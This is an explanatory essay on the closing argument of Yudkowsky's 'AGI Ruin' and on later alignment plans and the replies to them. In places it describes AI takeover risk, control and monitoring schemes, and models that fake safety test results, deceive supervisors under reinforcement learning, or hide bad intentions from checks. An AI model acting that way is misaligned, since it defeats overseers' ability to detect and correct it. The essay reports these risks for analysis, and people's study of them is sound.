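# "Surviving worlds have a plan": the closing argument of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin"

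## What the last five points of "AGI Ruin" say

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022, lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone on Earth. AGI means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task at least as well as a human. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* credits him as a founding researcher of AI alignment, the attempt to get an AI to pursue what its makers intend. In Section A (points 1 to 9), he argues that the problem is deadly and that nobody can escape it by building only weak systems. Section B (10 to 36) covers the technical obstacles, and Section C (37 to 43) covers the people working on them. At the end of Section C, he argues from these people's conduct that our world lacks two things a "surviving world" would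 have: a plan made long ago, and many people finding deadly problems without being told to look.

A surviving world is a possible course of history in which humanity lives through the arrival of AGI. Yudkowsky uses the idea to ask what an observer in 2022 should expect to see if humanity were going to survive.

### A low bar and a single try

The ending relies on two ideas from earlier in the list. The first is that Yudkowsky sets a low bar for alignment. In the preamble to MIRI's copy of *AGI Ruin*, he says he isn't asking for mathematical proofs of safety or exact agreement with human values. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some decisive engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". A surviving world therefore need not be safe or happy. The second idea is that alignment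 is possible in principle. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

They lack the textbook and the chance to write it by the usual method of failing and trying again. The reason is the other idea, the "first critical try" of point 3, which is the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone. Until then, researchers can learn from weaker systems, whose failures they survive. If the first critical try goes badly enough, nobody is left to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to the lack of a second try.

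The notion has caused much argument. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, called it "a bit slippery" and asked whether it applies only to AI or to many other undertakings as well. Yudkowsky's fuller restatement, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, applies it to many, including wars for national survival, most start-ups, and space probes. One example is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. The engineers had known they could never repair it in person, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Nobody regained contact, and without the radio link the engineers had no way to fix the error.

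In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky grants that people can learn from weaker AIs, that a superintelligence need not win in an instant, and that some mistakes with one might be survivable. He argues that any theory of how to survive a dangerous AI has to come from experiments on AIs that were not dangerous, and that the theory may fail when the conditions change. Lending a trustee ten dollars, for example, doesn't show whether he is safe with a billion. How much carries over from weak systems to strong ones is a matter of degree, and *Irretrievability* offers analogies but no measurement of it. This bears on the end of the list because people without a plan usually get by through trial and error, and if that is not available, they have to rely on foresight.

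### From the null string to the surviving world

Section C opens with two points about why the field will not correct itself. In point 37, Yudkowsky describes the young optimist who takes on a hard problem, ignores the veterans and learns from failure. He adds that if the first major failure kills everyone, there will never be any veterans. He is harsher in point 38, where he argues that people in AI safety mostly pick problems on which they can publish a success, that the field cannot recognise real progress, and that another billion dollars would buy "mostly noise".

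In point 39, Yudkowsky says he worked out the dangers with "the null string as input", a programmer's phrase for starting from nothing. He finds it hard to expect real alignment work from anyone who needed a persuasive argument to see the problem. He calls the ability to see it without one "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" and cannot train it into others, though he suspects it is related to security mindset, the habit of looking for how one's own design will fail.

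Point 40 argues that hiring brilliant people may not work as a remedy for the ability's rarity. Recognised geniuses have usually come up in fields where results quickly prove right or wrong, and they may do worse where results don't. They also chose fields in which talent shows, which were not necessarily the fields that most needed them. And any given person probably lacks a rare ability. Paying famous minds $5 million apiece would therefore probably disappoint, and the funders could not tell, because they cannot judge the work either. Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, are a better bet than a stranger off the street. He would have more hope, though "not significant hope", in separating two kinds of payment: large rewards, credibly promised, for anyone who turns out to have done good work, and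 advance payments to people who might do some.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts much of the list, replied to it point by point in *On AGI Ruin* (2022). Mowshowitz called the reward an excellent idea but doubted that it would solve the problem of motivation, because anyone who understands how unlikely success is will expect to be paid nothing. Mowshowitz also saw some merit in the $5 million cheque. It costs the same as 25 grants of $200,000, and one person who grasped the difficulty might at least fail without making matters worse, while the 25 recipients might do harm. But a genius introduced to the subject could end up advancing AGI itself. Mowshowitz thought this was the crux and did not know which side was right.

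Point 41 applies the standard to the list's readers. To be a core alignment researcher, someone needs "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch", not just to read it and agree. Perhaps some of this is vanity, but Yudkowsky reasons that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, and that noticing and repairing the mistakes takes the same ability as producing the list. Apparently nobody else had produced one, although he had spent about five years on other things. He allows that somebody may have known it all and been unable to write it up, but he has little hope of this. After 21 years in the field, he concludes that humanity has "only one gamepiece that can do that", and that surviving worlds don't look like this.

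In point 42, Yudkowsky writes that surviving worlds have had a written plan for several decades, and that "the plan is not secret". In our world, he says, every candidate plan fails as soon as he points out its holes, and most organisations have no plan because he has not found the time to shout at them. He adds that few even realise they should write a "pretend plan" to look better, one good enough to fool effective altruists (members of a philanthropic movement that funds much of this work) who are too modest to trust their own judgment.

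Point 43 describes a surviving world. Pointing out deadly problems there is not left to "one tired guy with health problems". Key people look for flaws in their own plans, whereas in our world they propose solutions and leave it to somebody else to refute them. Work began earlier, and half of the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. Many people there raise problems that might one day kill everyone, and they have no special standing for it because ordinary geniuses do the same. Others respond with a plan for a solution or a reason why the problem should not arise. In our world, Yudkowsky says, the response is an "uncomfortable shrug" and a remark about waiting for experimental evidence.

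### Two tests in one passage

These points contain two separate tests, and Yudkowsky passes from one to the other without marking the change.

Under the unprompted-discovery test in points 39 and 41, a person must be able to find the lethal problems without being told about them to be a core researcher. The test depends on four premises.

1. The existing list of problems is incomplete and partly wrong.
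2. Experiments will not put it right in time, because the failure that would teach the most is fatal.
3. The ability to put it right by thinking is the same as the ability to have written it unaided.
4. Anyone with that ability would probably have shown it by 2022.

Yudkowsky weakens the fourth when he grants that some people may know the problems but be unable to write them up. He states the third without arguing for it, though much of the argument depends on it. Someone who had to be shown the first 43 problems might still find the forty-fourth.

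In point 42, "AGI Ruin" argues that a civilisation that was going to survive would already have a written, public plan that withstands criticism. The premises of this plan test are more about history than about talent.

1. There is only one critical try.
2. A civilisation gets through such a try by preparing for it, and preparation on that scale produces a public plan long in advance.
3. No plan that informed critics could not quickly take apart existed in 2022.

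If all three hold, ours is not a surviving world. The second premise can be put as a matter of probability. Learning that there is no plan multiplies the odds of survival by this ratio:

P(no plan | survival) / P(no plan | ruin)

If every surviving world has a plan, the numerator is zero, and so are the odds of survival. Suppose instead that half of the surviving worlds have no plan, and almost none of the doomed worlds have one either. Then the missing plan only about halves the odds, which is bad news but far from proof of doom. Yudkowsky states categorically that surviving worlds have a plan, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz doubted this premise, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others also replied to the passage.

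A civilisation could pass one test and fail the other. One gifted person might write a sound plan that nobody else could have checked, or a field full of sharp critics might never settle on a plan. Yudkowsky connects the two tests in point 42, where he blames the lack of plans on people who have no "internal voice of caution". Both tests also use him as the standard, since a plan fails when he sees the holes in it and a researcher qualifies by being his peer. Other people can apply the tests only by putting informed critics in his place.

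Yudkowsky presents the plan and the vigilant researchers as necessary signs of survival, not sufficient ones. "A lot of those better worlds will die anyways," he writes, because the problem is hard to solve on a first try. Read literally, his deadline for the plan had passed decades before 2022, so no plan published since 2022 could meet it. A reader who wants to apply his test to later events has to drop the deadline and keep the other criteria.

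### Dignity, and the wrong way to think about lucky worlds

In the last line of the list, Yudkowsky says that the better worlds that die will do so "with more dignity than this". He had given "dignity" a technical meaning two months earlier, in a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post came out on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, as Jakub Kraus (2025) noted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book Yudkowsky later wrote with Nate Soares. Apart from the title and a joking hint at the end, it was serious. Yudkowsky thought survival so unlikely that aiming at it directly would only discourage people, so he proposed that they work for dignity, which he measured in humanity's log odds of survival.

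Odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of ruin, and taking their logarithm makes changes in small chances easier to see. Going from a 1 per cent to a 2 per cent chance adds about one bit (a doubling of the odds), while going from 50 to 51 per cent adds only about 0.06 bits. On this scale a project that doubles a tiny chance counts for a lot, even if the chance rounds to zero before and after. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, restated the aim as maximising the log odds of survival and objected mainly to the framing, as depressing and likely to sap people's motivation. The last line of the list therefore means that a world that had a plan and died had better odds than ours, and has little to do with bearing or composure.

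The April post also warns against a mistake that talk of surviving worlds can encourage. Someone whose plan works only if alignment is easy may decide to assume that it is, since everybody dies otherwise. Yudkowsky replies that people never stop at one such assumption. A person who makes three, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of less than 1 per cent. In point 42 he asks what a surviving world would look like, compares it with the facts and accepts the bad news, rather than assuming survival and adjusting the facts to fit.

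The two posts describe survivors somewhat differently. In the June post, they have had a public plan for decades. In the April post, they saw that their situation was terrible and kept working in it until part of their understanding of the problem proved wrong in their favour and they were able to take advantage of that. This description fits a world that has already failed the plan test but still has a small chance of survival. Yudkowsky would presumably have put our world in that category.

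## Whether a surviving world needs a written plan

### The case for one

If Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, the makers of an AI able to kill everyone have to find their mistakes before they switch it on. Mowshowitz, who accepts this step, writes that "attempts that can't kill you aren't real attempts", so they don't show whether a solution works.

Yudkowsky is less absolute in *AGI Ruin*. In point 13 he considers provoking a dangerous behaviour early, such as acting aligned to deceive the programmers, in a system too weak to do harm. For this to be enough, researchers would have to foresee every later problem, reproduce each one in the laboratory, and find solutions that still hold in the stronger system. Foreseeing the problems is work done on paper, and a list of them with an answer to each is already a large part of a plan. This seems the best reason to think that survivors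 would have one.

*A challenge for AGI organizations*, a forum post that also relays Yudkowsky's low opinion of the leading companies' planning, gives the reasons for writing the plan down. Writing a plan is useful, even though nobody should expect events to follow it, because it makes a project state its crucial assumptions in one place. People can then notice that two assumptions conflict, or that new information has overturned one and the rest of the strategy has to change. Publishing the plan lets the whole field argue about it, which matters because people are bad at seeing the flaws in their own work.

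All of this shows that a plan would help. It doesn't establish Yudkowsky's stronger claim that surviving worlds have one, because a plan could help a great deal even if some worlds survived without it. In a later comment, he wrote that he doesn't expect paper solutions to work, and that humanity should back off and augment its intelligence before going on. A plan that satisfied him might therefore be largely a plan to stop AGI development.

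### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano replied on 19 June 2022, two weeks after Yudkowsky's list came out, with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. In disagreement 26 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says he doesn't think surviving worlds have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense. He adds that Yudkowsky seems to have no accurate picture of what successful plans look like in practice, and that he sees no reason to defer to Yudkowsky about it. He gives no argument there, so any support has to come from other items on his own list.

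One of these is disagreement 1, in which Christiano accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try but denies that people can learn nothing from earlier failures. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Researchers can already get feedback from toy models of alignment failures, from standards they can't yet meet for understanding the inside of an AI, and from theoretical questions they can't yet answer. But nothing forces a company to solve these problems before it builds AGI. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

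The accusation is a little unfair, since points 3 and 13 both allow for learning from weak systems. The pseudonymous writer lc made the same complaint about Christiano's reading of point 13, though lc's reassessment, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, otherwise mostly favours Christiano. Yudkowsky and Christiano really disagree about how much the early lessons are worth, and lc found that four years of progress had matched Christiano's predictions better. The sudden leap in ability that Yudkowsky warned of had not arrived by April 2026, and AI companies were relying on small steps, adjusting their safety methods with each new model.

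More steps mean more chances to learn before the critical try. But lc concedes that the approach may not work, depending on how powerful a system people can build before they lose control of it. One commenter pointed out that danger need not grow in step with ability. Each model in a series could pass its safety tests until one, only slightly more capable than the last, fakes the results, and the steady progress before it would give little warning.

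In disagreement 13, Christiano argues that holes in current plans don't show that a line of research will fail. Someone who says the research will succeed is claiming that some version of it will work, and today's objections may not apply to the version future researchers choose. To show that the research is hopeless, a critic has to address the best existing proposals and ask whether the objections will still be hard to overcome once people know more. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky has done neither. His argument weakens the step from "every candidate plan has holes" to "no plan can be found", though somebody still has to find a working version in time and recognise it.

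In Disagreement 12, Christiano questions Yudkowsky's authority. He says that Yudkowsky's view of how research works has no grounding in the history of science or in experience of a working discipline, and he cites two forecasts that proved wrong. Yudkowsky expected physicists to turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, and he thought real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. These errors are a reason not to take his word on what surviving worlds do, but they don't affect the argument based on having only one try.

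Disagreement 21 may matter most for the plan test. Christiano says that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several might be enough. In Yudkowsky's April post, three assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance, all had to hold. If any one of three independent hopes with those odds is enough, the chance of success is about 49 per cent. Such a world might survive without anybody knowing beforehand which hope would succeed, and so without a plan in any strong sense. The 49 per cent figure depends heavily on the hopes being independent. If all three need AI to show its faults while it is still weak, they may fail together, and the chance falls back towards one in five.

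Christiano also concedes, in agreement 9, that on some of the highest-level questions people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning, because they can sell useful AI without solving alignment. In agreement 18 he says that no current plan has a particularly high chance of working without a lot of iteration. By his rough description, people in 2022 intended to learn about the problem if it turned out to be real, and to improve their approach along the way. He thinks that if the problem is severe and arrives quickly, a clearer plan made further in advance would be better, and that starting with something that looked workable on paper "would put us in a much better situation".

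### What counts as a plan

A commenter under Christiano's post asked him what the plan was, if he thought there was one, and added that a written, public plan would still be noticeably reassuring. Christiano replied that most worlds, surviving or not, don't have a plan of the kind Yudkowsky is asking about. He thought the best worlds would have many very good plans and extensive analysis of them, even if other things influenced decisions more. He also said that our world had no plan that would work with acceptably high probability and stand up to mildly pessimistic assumptions.

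The two men nearly agree about the facts of 2022, but they disagree about what those facts imply and partly about what "plan" means. Another commenter thought the question was how detailed something must be to count as a plan, and doubted that the Wright brothers, when they set out to fly, had one Yudkowsky would have accepted. The reply was that the Wright brothers could use trial and error. Yudkowsky claims only that people need a detailed plan when they can't try again.

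"Plan" can mean at least three things here:

- A full technical design sets out how to build an aligned AGI and why it would stay aligned. Christiano guessed that if alignment is hard, whatever people end up doing won't follow any existing plan very closely, whether they succeed or fail.
- A branching strategy sets out what to do as the facts come in: which test results would make a company stop, for how long, and what happens if a competitor carries on.
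- A research programme is a commitment to keep working on the problem until somebody solves it. Whether this has a hole in it depends on how hard the problem is, which is what the two sides were arguing about to begin with.

A commenter on *AGI Ruin* suggests something close to the branching strategy, asking readers to imagine that they are running the first project to develop AGI and to work out what they would want to have prepared two or six years ahead. A more recent example is "AI 2040", which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo presented with five possible futures in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He presented it under the motto that plans are useless but planning is indispensable.

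Christiano's answers suggest that a strategy was missing in 2022 as well as a design. Many people hoped to delay AGI by six months to two years if things looked risky, and had thought about how to get enough agreement for it, but he would not say there was "a plan". This admission is more damaging than the lack of a design, because a company can decide in advance what would make it stop, while a design may depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

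### Eight answers from DeepMind

In August 2022, members of the alignment team at the AI company DeepMind published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight of them had anonymously rated their agreement with each of the 43 points and added comments. They spoke for themselves, not for the company.

Point 42 was one of the four that drew the most disagreement. The team wrote in summary that the kind of plan they thought Yudkowsky meant "does not seem necessary for a world to survive". One respondent disagreed, arguing that, depending on what "plan" means, either there already is one or many surviving worlds don't have one. Another marked the point unclear because they didn't know how "overdetermined" the building of dangerous AGI is, that is, whether it would happen almost regardless of what anyone did.

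Point 43 was among the most controversial. One respondent mostly agreed, especially that too few people understood the risks. Another wrote that anyone with a lower estimate of doom basically has to disagree, and that there was no real argument to respond to. As the second response suggests, someone who already expects humanity to survive will take our world as a fair picture of a surviving one, whether or not it has a plan. Simply telling them that surviving worlds look different gives them no reason to change their mind.

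The same people agreed more with Yudkowsky about the single try. The published comments on point 3 all mostly agree with it, though two respondents called it misleading and cited Christiano's first disagreement. They could accept the premise and reject the conclusion because they expected to learn more along the way.

Eight people from one team at a company building AGI are a small sample, and they had reason to hope that their employer's way of working was survivable. All eight had read the list at some time, but some looked at the original points when rating them and others looked at short summaries. The summary of point 42 was that surviving worlds "probably have a plan for how to survive by this point", which leaves out that the plan is written, public and decades old. The summary claims less than Yudkowsky's original, so disagreeing with it is a stronger rejection. The summary of point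 43 was that not enough people had noticed or understood the risks, which a person could accept without accepting anything about surviving worlds.

The team regretted asking for a single rating instead of two separate scores. People often agreed with a statement but not with how much it mattered for the risk, and many of these cases ended up in the middle of the scale. In a later note, the organiser guessed that the results still held, perhaps with a shift towards disagreement, but had not repeated the survey and knew of no other group that had run it.

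### Getting through on luck

Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023), titled in reply to Yudkowsky's "death with dignity", gives the fullest account of how a world without much of a plan might survive. Even if the field of AI safety hardly grew from then on and produced no surprising insights, Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that "luck could be enough" should be the default view, because a takeover is a fairly specific event and the burden of proof lies with anyone who says it is certain.

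In the first stage of his story, somebody builds AI of roughly human ability, and it turns out to be easy to align, or crude measures are enough. Companies might train some AIs to look for dangers in others, or attack their own systems to expose bad behaviour, perhaps mainly for fear of lawsuits. In the second stage, the safe systems, which greatly outnumber the dangerous ones, help with the remaining problems. They might find a cheap alignment method that works for stronger AI, demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose controls, or patch security holes so well that even very capable AIs can be contained.

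Karnofsky grants that it is easy to name ways this could fail, and lists three: AI might shoot past human level too quickly, human-level ability might bring ambitious goals of its own, and a few misaligned AIs might do fatal damage even when outnumbered. He thinks each is plausible but less than 50 per cent likely. However, any one of them could be enough to cause failure. If each had a 40 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of escaping all three would be about 22 per cent. That is still above his 10 per cent, and doom would be far from certain.

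He adds that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, citing the eradication of smallpox, cheap solar power and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. Gaping holes in a bednet don't prove that the net is useless, let alone that the person under it will get malaria. The analogy is a good answer to the idea that a plan with holes is worthless. The examples are weaker, because a vaccination campaign that misses a village can go back, and a failed solar subsidy can be replaced. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AGI, but the good record there might be luck. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Success without dignity* was gloomier about the record in general, and saw social media and obesity as signs that society isn't getting any better at fixing the harm its inventions do.

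One piece of luck has since diminished. Karnofsky was encouraged that the best models of early 2023 had learned mostly by predicting text and had undergone very little reinforcement learning, in which an AI is rewarded for results and may learn that deceiving its supervisors brings reward. He guessed that this would get worse. By 2026, according to lc, companies were spending billions of dollars on reinforcement learning environments.

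### How much a missing plan tells

The disagreement can be put in numbers, all of them invented for illustration. Take 100 surviving worlds and 100 doomed ones, so that the chance of survival starts at 50 per cent. Suppose that 80 of the survivors have a plan by now and 20 of the doomed worlds do. Then 20 survivors and 80 doomed worlds have none, and an observer who sees no plan should put survival at 20 in 100. If only 30 of the survivors and 10 of the doomed worlds have a plan, the worlds without one are 70 survivors and 90 doomed, and survival falls only to about 44 per cent. The starting point matters too:

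| Survivors with a plan | Doomed worlds with a plan | Survival if it started at 10% | If it started at 50% | If it started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 3% | 20% | 69% |
| 30% | 10% | 8% | 44% | 88% |

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's argument belongs in the first row, where the starting point makes no difference. Christiano says that most worlds lack such a plan, whether or not they survive, which puts him near the last row.

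The shares of surviving and doomed worlds that have a plan depend on what counts as a plan. If it is a full technical design, perhaps 10 per cent of surviving worlds have one at this stage and no doomed world does, so not having one lowers the chance of survival only from 50 to 47 per cent. If it is a research programme, our world already has one, so there is no absence to explain. The test is strongest for a branching strategy, because a careful civilisation could have one long before it knew the technical answer, and a careless one probably wouldn't bother.

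Nobody has a sample of surviving worlds from which to measure any of this, so people reason from other undertakings. Their conclusions depend largely on which ones they choose, since plans look dispensable in the case of the Wright brothers but essential for space probes. Someone who has already lowered their estimate because the field is small and started late also risks counting much of the same evidence twice if they lower it again for the missing plan. And if survivors have plans mainly because they are careful people, a careless world that wrote one in a hurry would improve its chances by much less than the table suggests.

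## Plans published since 2022 and the holes found in them

### The challenge to the companies

In August 2022 OpenAI published a short account of how it hoped to align its systems. It would train models on human feedback, train other models to help people judge the results, and eventually hand much of the alignment research to AI. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares disagreed with this approach, which they saw as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they wanted to praise OpenAI for having a plan and stating it. That December Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, wrote up their view in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*.

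They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same by agreeing on a plan, writing it down, and announcing it as the organisation's own. The plan could branch on things the company expected to learn later, and it could leave sensitive details vague. But it had to be more concrete than building AGI and trusting the builders to be conscientious. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that individuals there had parts of plans that their organisation had not agreed on.

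MIRI had not shown the companies a draft, and some readers thought it should have. One reader said they would be very surprised if either company had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if no agreed document existed. Bensinger said he would gladly correct the post if the companies' staff showed that MIRI was wrong. Another reader asked what MIRI's own plan was. The reply from MIRI's side was that it wasn't building AGI and had no organisational plan for solving alignment. Yudkowsky's institute would also have failed his test, although a critic can find holes in a plan without having one.

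### OpenAI's plan

Readers were challenged to criticise OpenAI's plan before MIRI did, and several people tried. The objection that has held up best is that an AI able to help with alignment research will probably also help make AI more powerful. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes Jan Leike, a co-author of the plan, making the same point in March 2022. He had noticed that most alignment experiments look like ordinary machine learning, so AI might automate both kinds of work at about the same time. He hoped to concentrate on tasks that helped alignment more.

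Another reader complained that OpenAI had stated or implied several critical assumptions without saying how it would learn if one was false, or what would then force it to change course, and called the result a "meta-plan". Leike welcomed the criticism and pointed readers to a longer defence, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which he published on 5 December 2022, though he did not expect it to persuade most of them.

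OpenAI's next statement came closer to a branching strategy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, showed a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond" to at least one outside critic, whose notes became *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models might shift, "in which case we would significantly change our plans". One reader took this to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop, but Altman gave no measurement that would trigger the change, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its word.

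In July 2023 OpenAI added a deadline to its plan. Leike told the podcast AXRP, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that his new team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, and that OpenAI had committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to the work. This was easier to check than anything else the companies had published by then. Less than a year later, in May 2024, Leike left for Anthropic and OpenAI dissolved the team.

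Leike kept the idea after he left. *Jan Leike*, a wiki page on his appearances in the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises a later post in which he argues that alignment is not solved but increasingly looks solvable. He reasons that if developers can be really confident in their existing models, they can have a system slightly short of superintelligence work on the problem and do thousands of researcher-years of work in a few months. The 2022 objection also applies to this version, as does the question of how anyone becomes confident enough in the first system to rely on its research.

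### DeepMind's and Anthropic's answers

DeepMind's alignment team shared slides on its strategy in March 2023. Unlike the survey of the year before, which collected individual opinions, the slides set out which of Yudkowsky's points the team's strategy took on board. The team accepted four of the hardest:

- A system's abilities spread readily to tasks nobody wanted it to do (point 8).
- Those abilities may spread further than its alignment does (21).
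- Rewarding the right behaviour does not ensure that a system acquires the right goals (16).
- Letting people correct it or switch it off does not come naturally to a system that pursues goals (23).

But the team thought that cooperation to slow AGI down was possible, which Yudkowsky denies in point 4. It agreed that the period of acute danger has to end somehow, but rejected his claim in point 6 that somebody must carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic use of AI that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. It also thought that people could solve the problem of correction and learn to read what goes on inside a model, however hard that might be.

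The team's strategy was to steer training away from dangerous models early, in the hope that its methods would never have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence. The researchers thought they had an advantage because they could restart training, choose all of a model's data and inspect its beliefs. They relied less than OpenAI on the basic training methods working by default, and more on tests that would reveal dangerous abilities or deception.

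Commenters found gaps within days. One pointed out that an item such as "mitigating goal misgeneralization" (stopping a model from learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training) is a problem to solve, with no method given for solving it. Another asked what would keep an aligned model from becoming misaligned. A team member answered that an aligned model would want to preserve its goals but would need some human help to extend them correctly to new situations. The team had warned that the slides were unfinished and that DeepMind had not officially endorsed them. It changed the post's title after readers took the slides for the whole plan.

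In April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a fuller version, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They proposed two lines of defence against misalignment. Better training and oversight should make the model safe, and monitoring and restricted access should limit the damage if it isn't. They assumed that AI would improve without large sudden jumps, which is much of what Yudkowsky disputes. If that assumption is wrong, the tests the company uses to decide when to add protection may fail too.

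Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, outlines a portfolio of research for worlds in which alignment turns out to be easy, hard or nearly impossible. In the last case, the company said it would try to raise the alarm. The strategy depends on the company being able to tell which of these worlds it is in.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has independent experts grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, none of the seven companies scored above a D for planning against existential risk. One reviewer wrote that none had anything like a coherent plan for keeping human-level AI under control.

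### The companies' approach in 2026

lc's reappraisal of "AGI Ruin", posted in April 2026, is kinder to the companies. lc calls their strategy of small steps iterative deployment, and thought that it "might very well be a false promise" but that nothing in Yudkowsky's list shows where it would break. On points 37 to 43, lc gave no verdict, explaining that someone outside the field had no experience with which to dispute them. The most detailed review of the list so far therefore leaves the plan test alone.

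Anthropic's plan, according to one commenter, is to "throw the kitchen sink" of its methods at each model and hope that this is enough by the time a model can start improving its successors. The commenter added that the company's own reports showed its confidence in its models' alignment falling, because its checks rely partly on models lacking the skill to hide bad intentions, which is becoming less true. lc had not read the reports but found the claim quite possible.

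In the same discussion, one commenter raised the old objection to OpenAI's plan, arguing that companies know how to make AI good at software engineering but have no idea how to make it good at alignment research, where answers are hard to verify. lc replied that companies already train models on parts of the job, such as reading transcripts for misbehaviour and catching models that cheat on their tasks. Another commenter said they knew of stronger published results for automated safety research than for automated capabilities research. The reply was that these were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence, which the commenter disputed. The plan has so far worked on the parts of alignment research that people can check, and the dispute is about the parts they can't.

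### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The fullest candidate for a plan in Yudkowsky's sense came from outside the companies. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published "AI 2040: Plan A", the scenario Daniel Kokotajlo has presented under the motto about planning. The forum thread on *AI 2040* lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. The scenario has more than a dozen supplements and, according to the company blog SmarterX, runs to 90 pages. The group announced it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive, and proposes to delay it to 2040.

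Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the delay in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, which the team estimates could find 98.5 per cent of them. All of these chips go into data centres that both countries can audit, so neither has to trust the other. Companies keep training models there, up to a limit on ability that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments pause at the level of the best human experts and put these AIs to work on alignment, under guard in case the AIs are not aligned themselves. People wait until they are very sure of the result before they give AIs control of such things as nuclear weapons,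 in about 2040, and allow superintelligence.

The team would not wait longer because arms control treaties tend to collapse within a few decades, somebody could use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips for a secret project, and better technology will eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware too common to track. It also sketches what a government could do if there is no deal: sabotage its rivals, use its lead to work on safety, race, or, in "Plan S", shut everything down.

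One commenter on Plan A's announcement argued that controlling chips is not enough if researchers remain free to publish, because somebody may discover how to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A would increase that risk by requiring companies to publish all of their research except the models themselves. The requirement is meant to let outsiders check the companies' safety claims, and to give companies less reason to pay for discoveries they would have to share. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting what researchers may tell each other would have benefits as well as drawbacks, and was open to it if the political will appeared.

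The plan does include regulation to slow the discovery of better methods, but another commenter doubted that it would work. In the scenario they imagined, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a smoother product, academics notice that the model has become subtly cleverer, and an understaffed American regulator takes months to raise the matter with a busy president. By then everyone has copied the method. The commenter would dismantle the chip factories instead, since factories are easier to police than ideas. An author replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A, not sure", but worried that a hidden stock of chips would give its owner a bigger advantage in a world with few chips.

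Soares raised the objection closest to MIRI's own concerns. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes him as calling Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen. Soares doubted that it would work as written, because people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thought the honest answer was probably that nobody should build superintelligence by anything like present methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He hoped the attempt would produce enough evidence to move world leaders to Plan S. Mowshowitz quotes no reply from Yudkowsky, but Soares's verdict differs from Yudkowsky's 2022 account, in which every candidate plan failed as soon as he pointed out its holes. Soares considered the hole he found probably fatal, but still thought that trying the plan "doesn't look completely fatal".

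The politics drew more criticism than the engineering. Some of the people Mowshowitz quotes believe that no deal could be acceptable to both countries, because China would never agree to stay behind and America would never give up its lead. Others see controls on computing as a path to authoritarian government, or don't expect superintelligence soon and so see no reason to make sacrifices for a delay. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the authors explain why a deal would be good for China but not why it would be good for Xi Jinping and his circle, who would have to sign it.

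Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to any big plan made in advance. He thinks societies do best by trial and error, except with a few dangers such as engineered diseases, and that Plan A fixes too much beforehand and gives governments tools of repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that ten extra years would allow far more trial and error than a race, in which a company might have a few months to test its alignment methods before having to rely on them. This is a good reply if the danger comes as fast as the Plan A team expects, but someone who expects slow progress would expect to have those years without a treaty.

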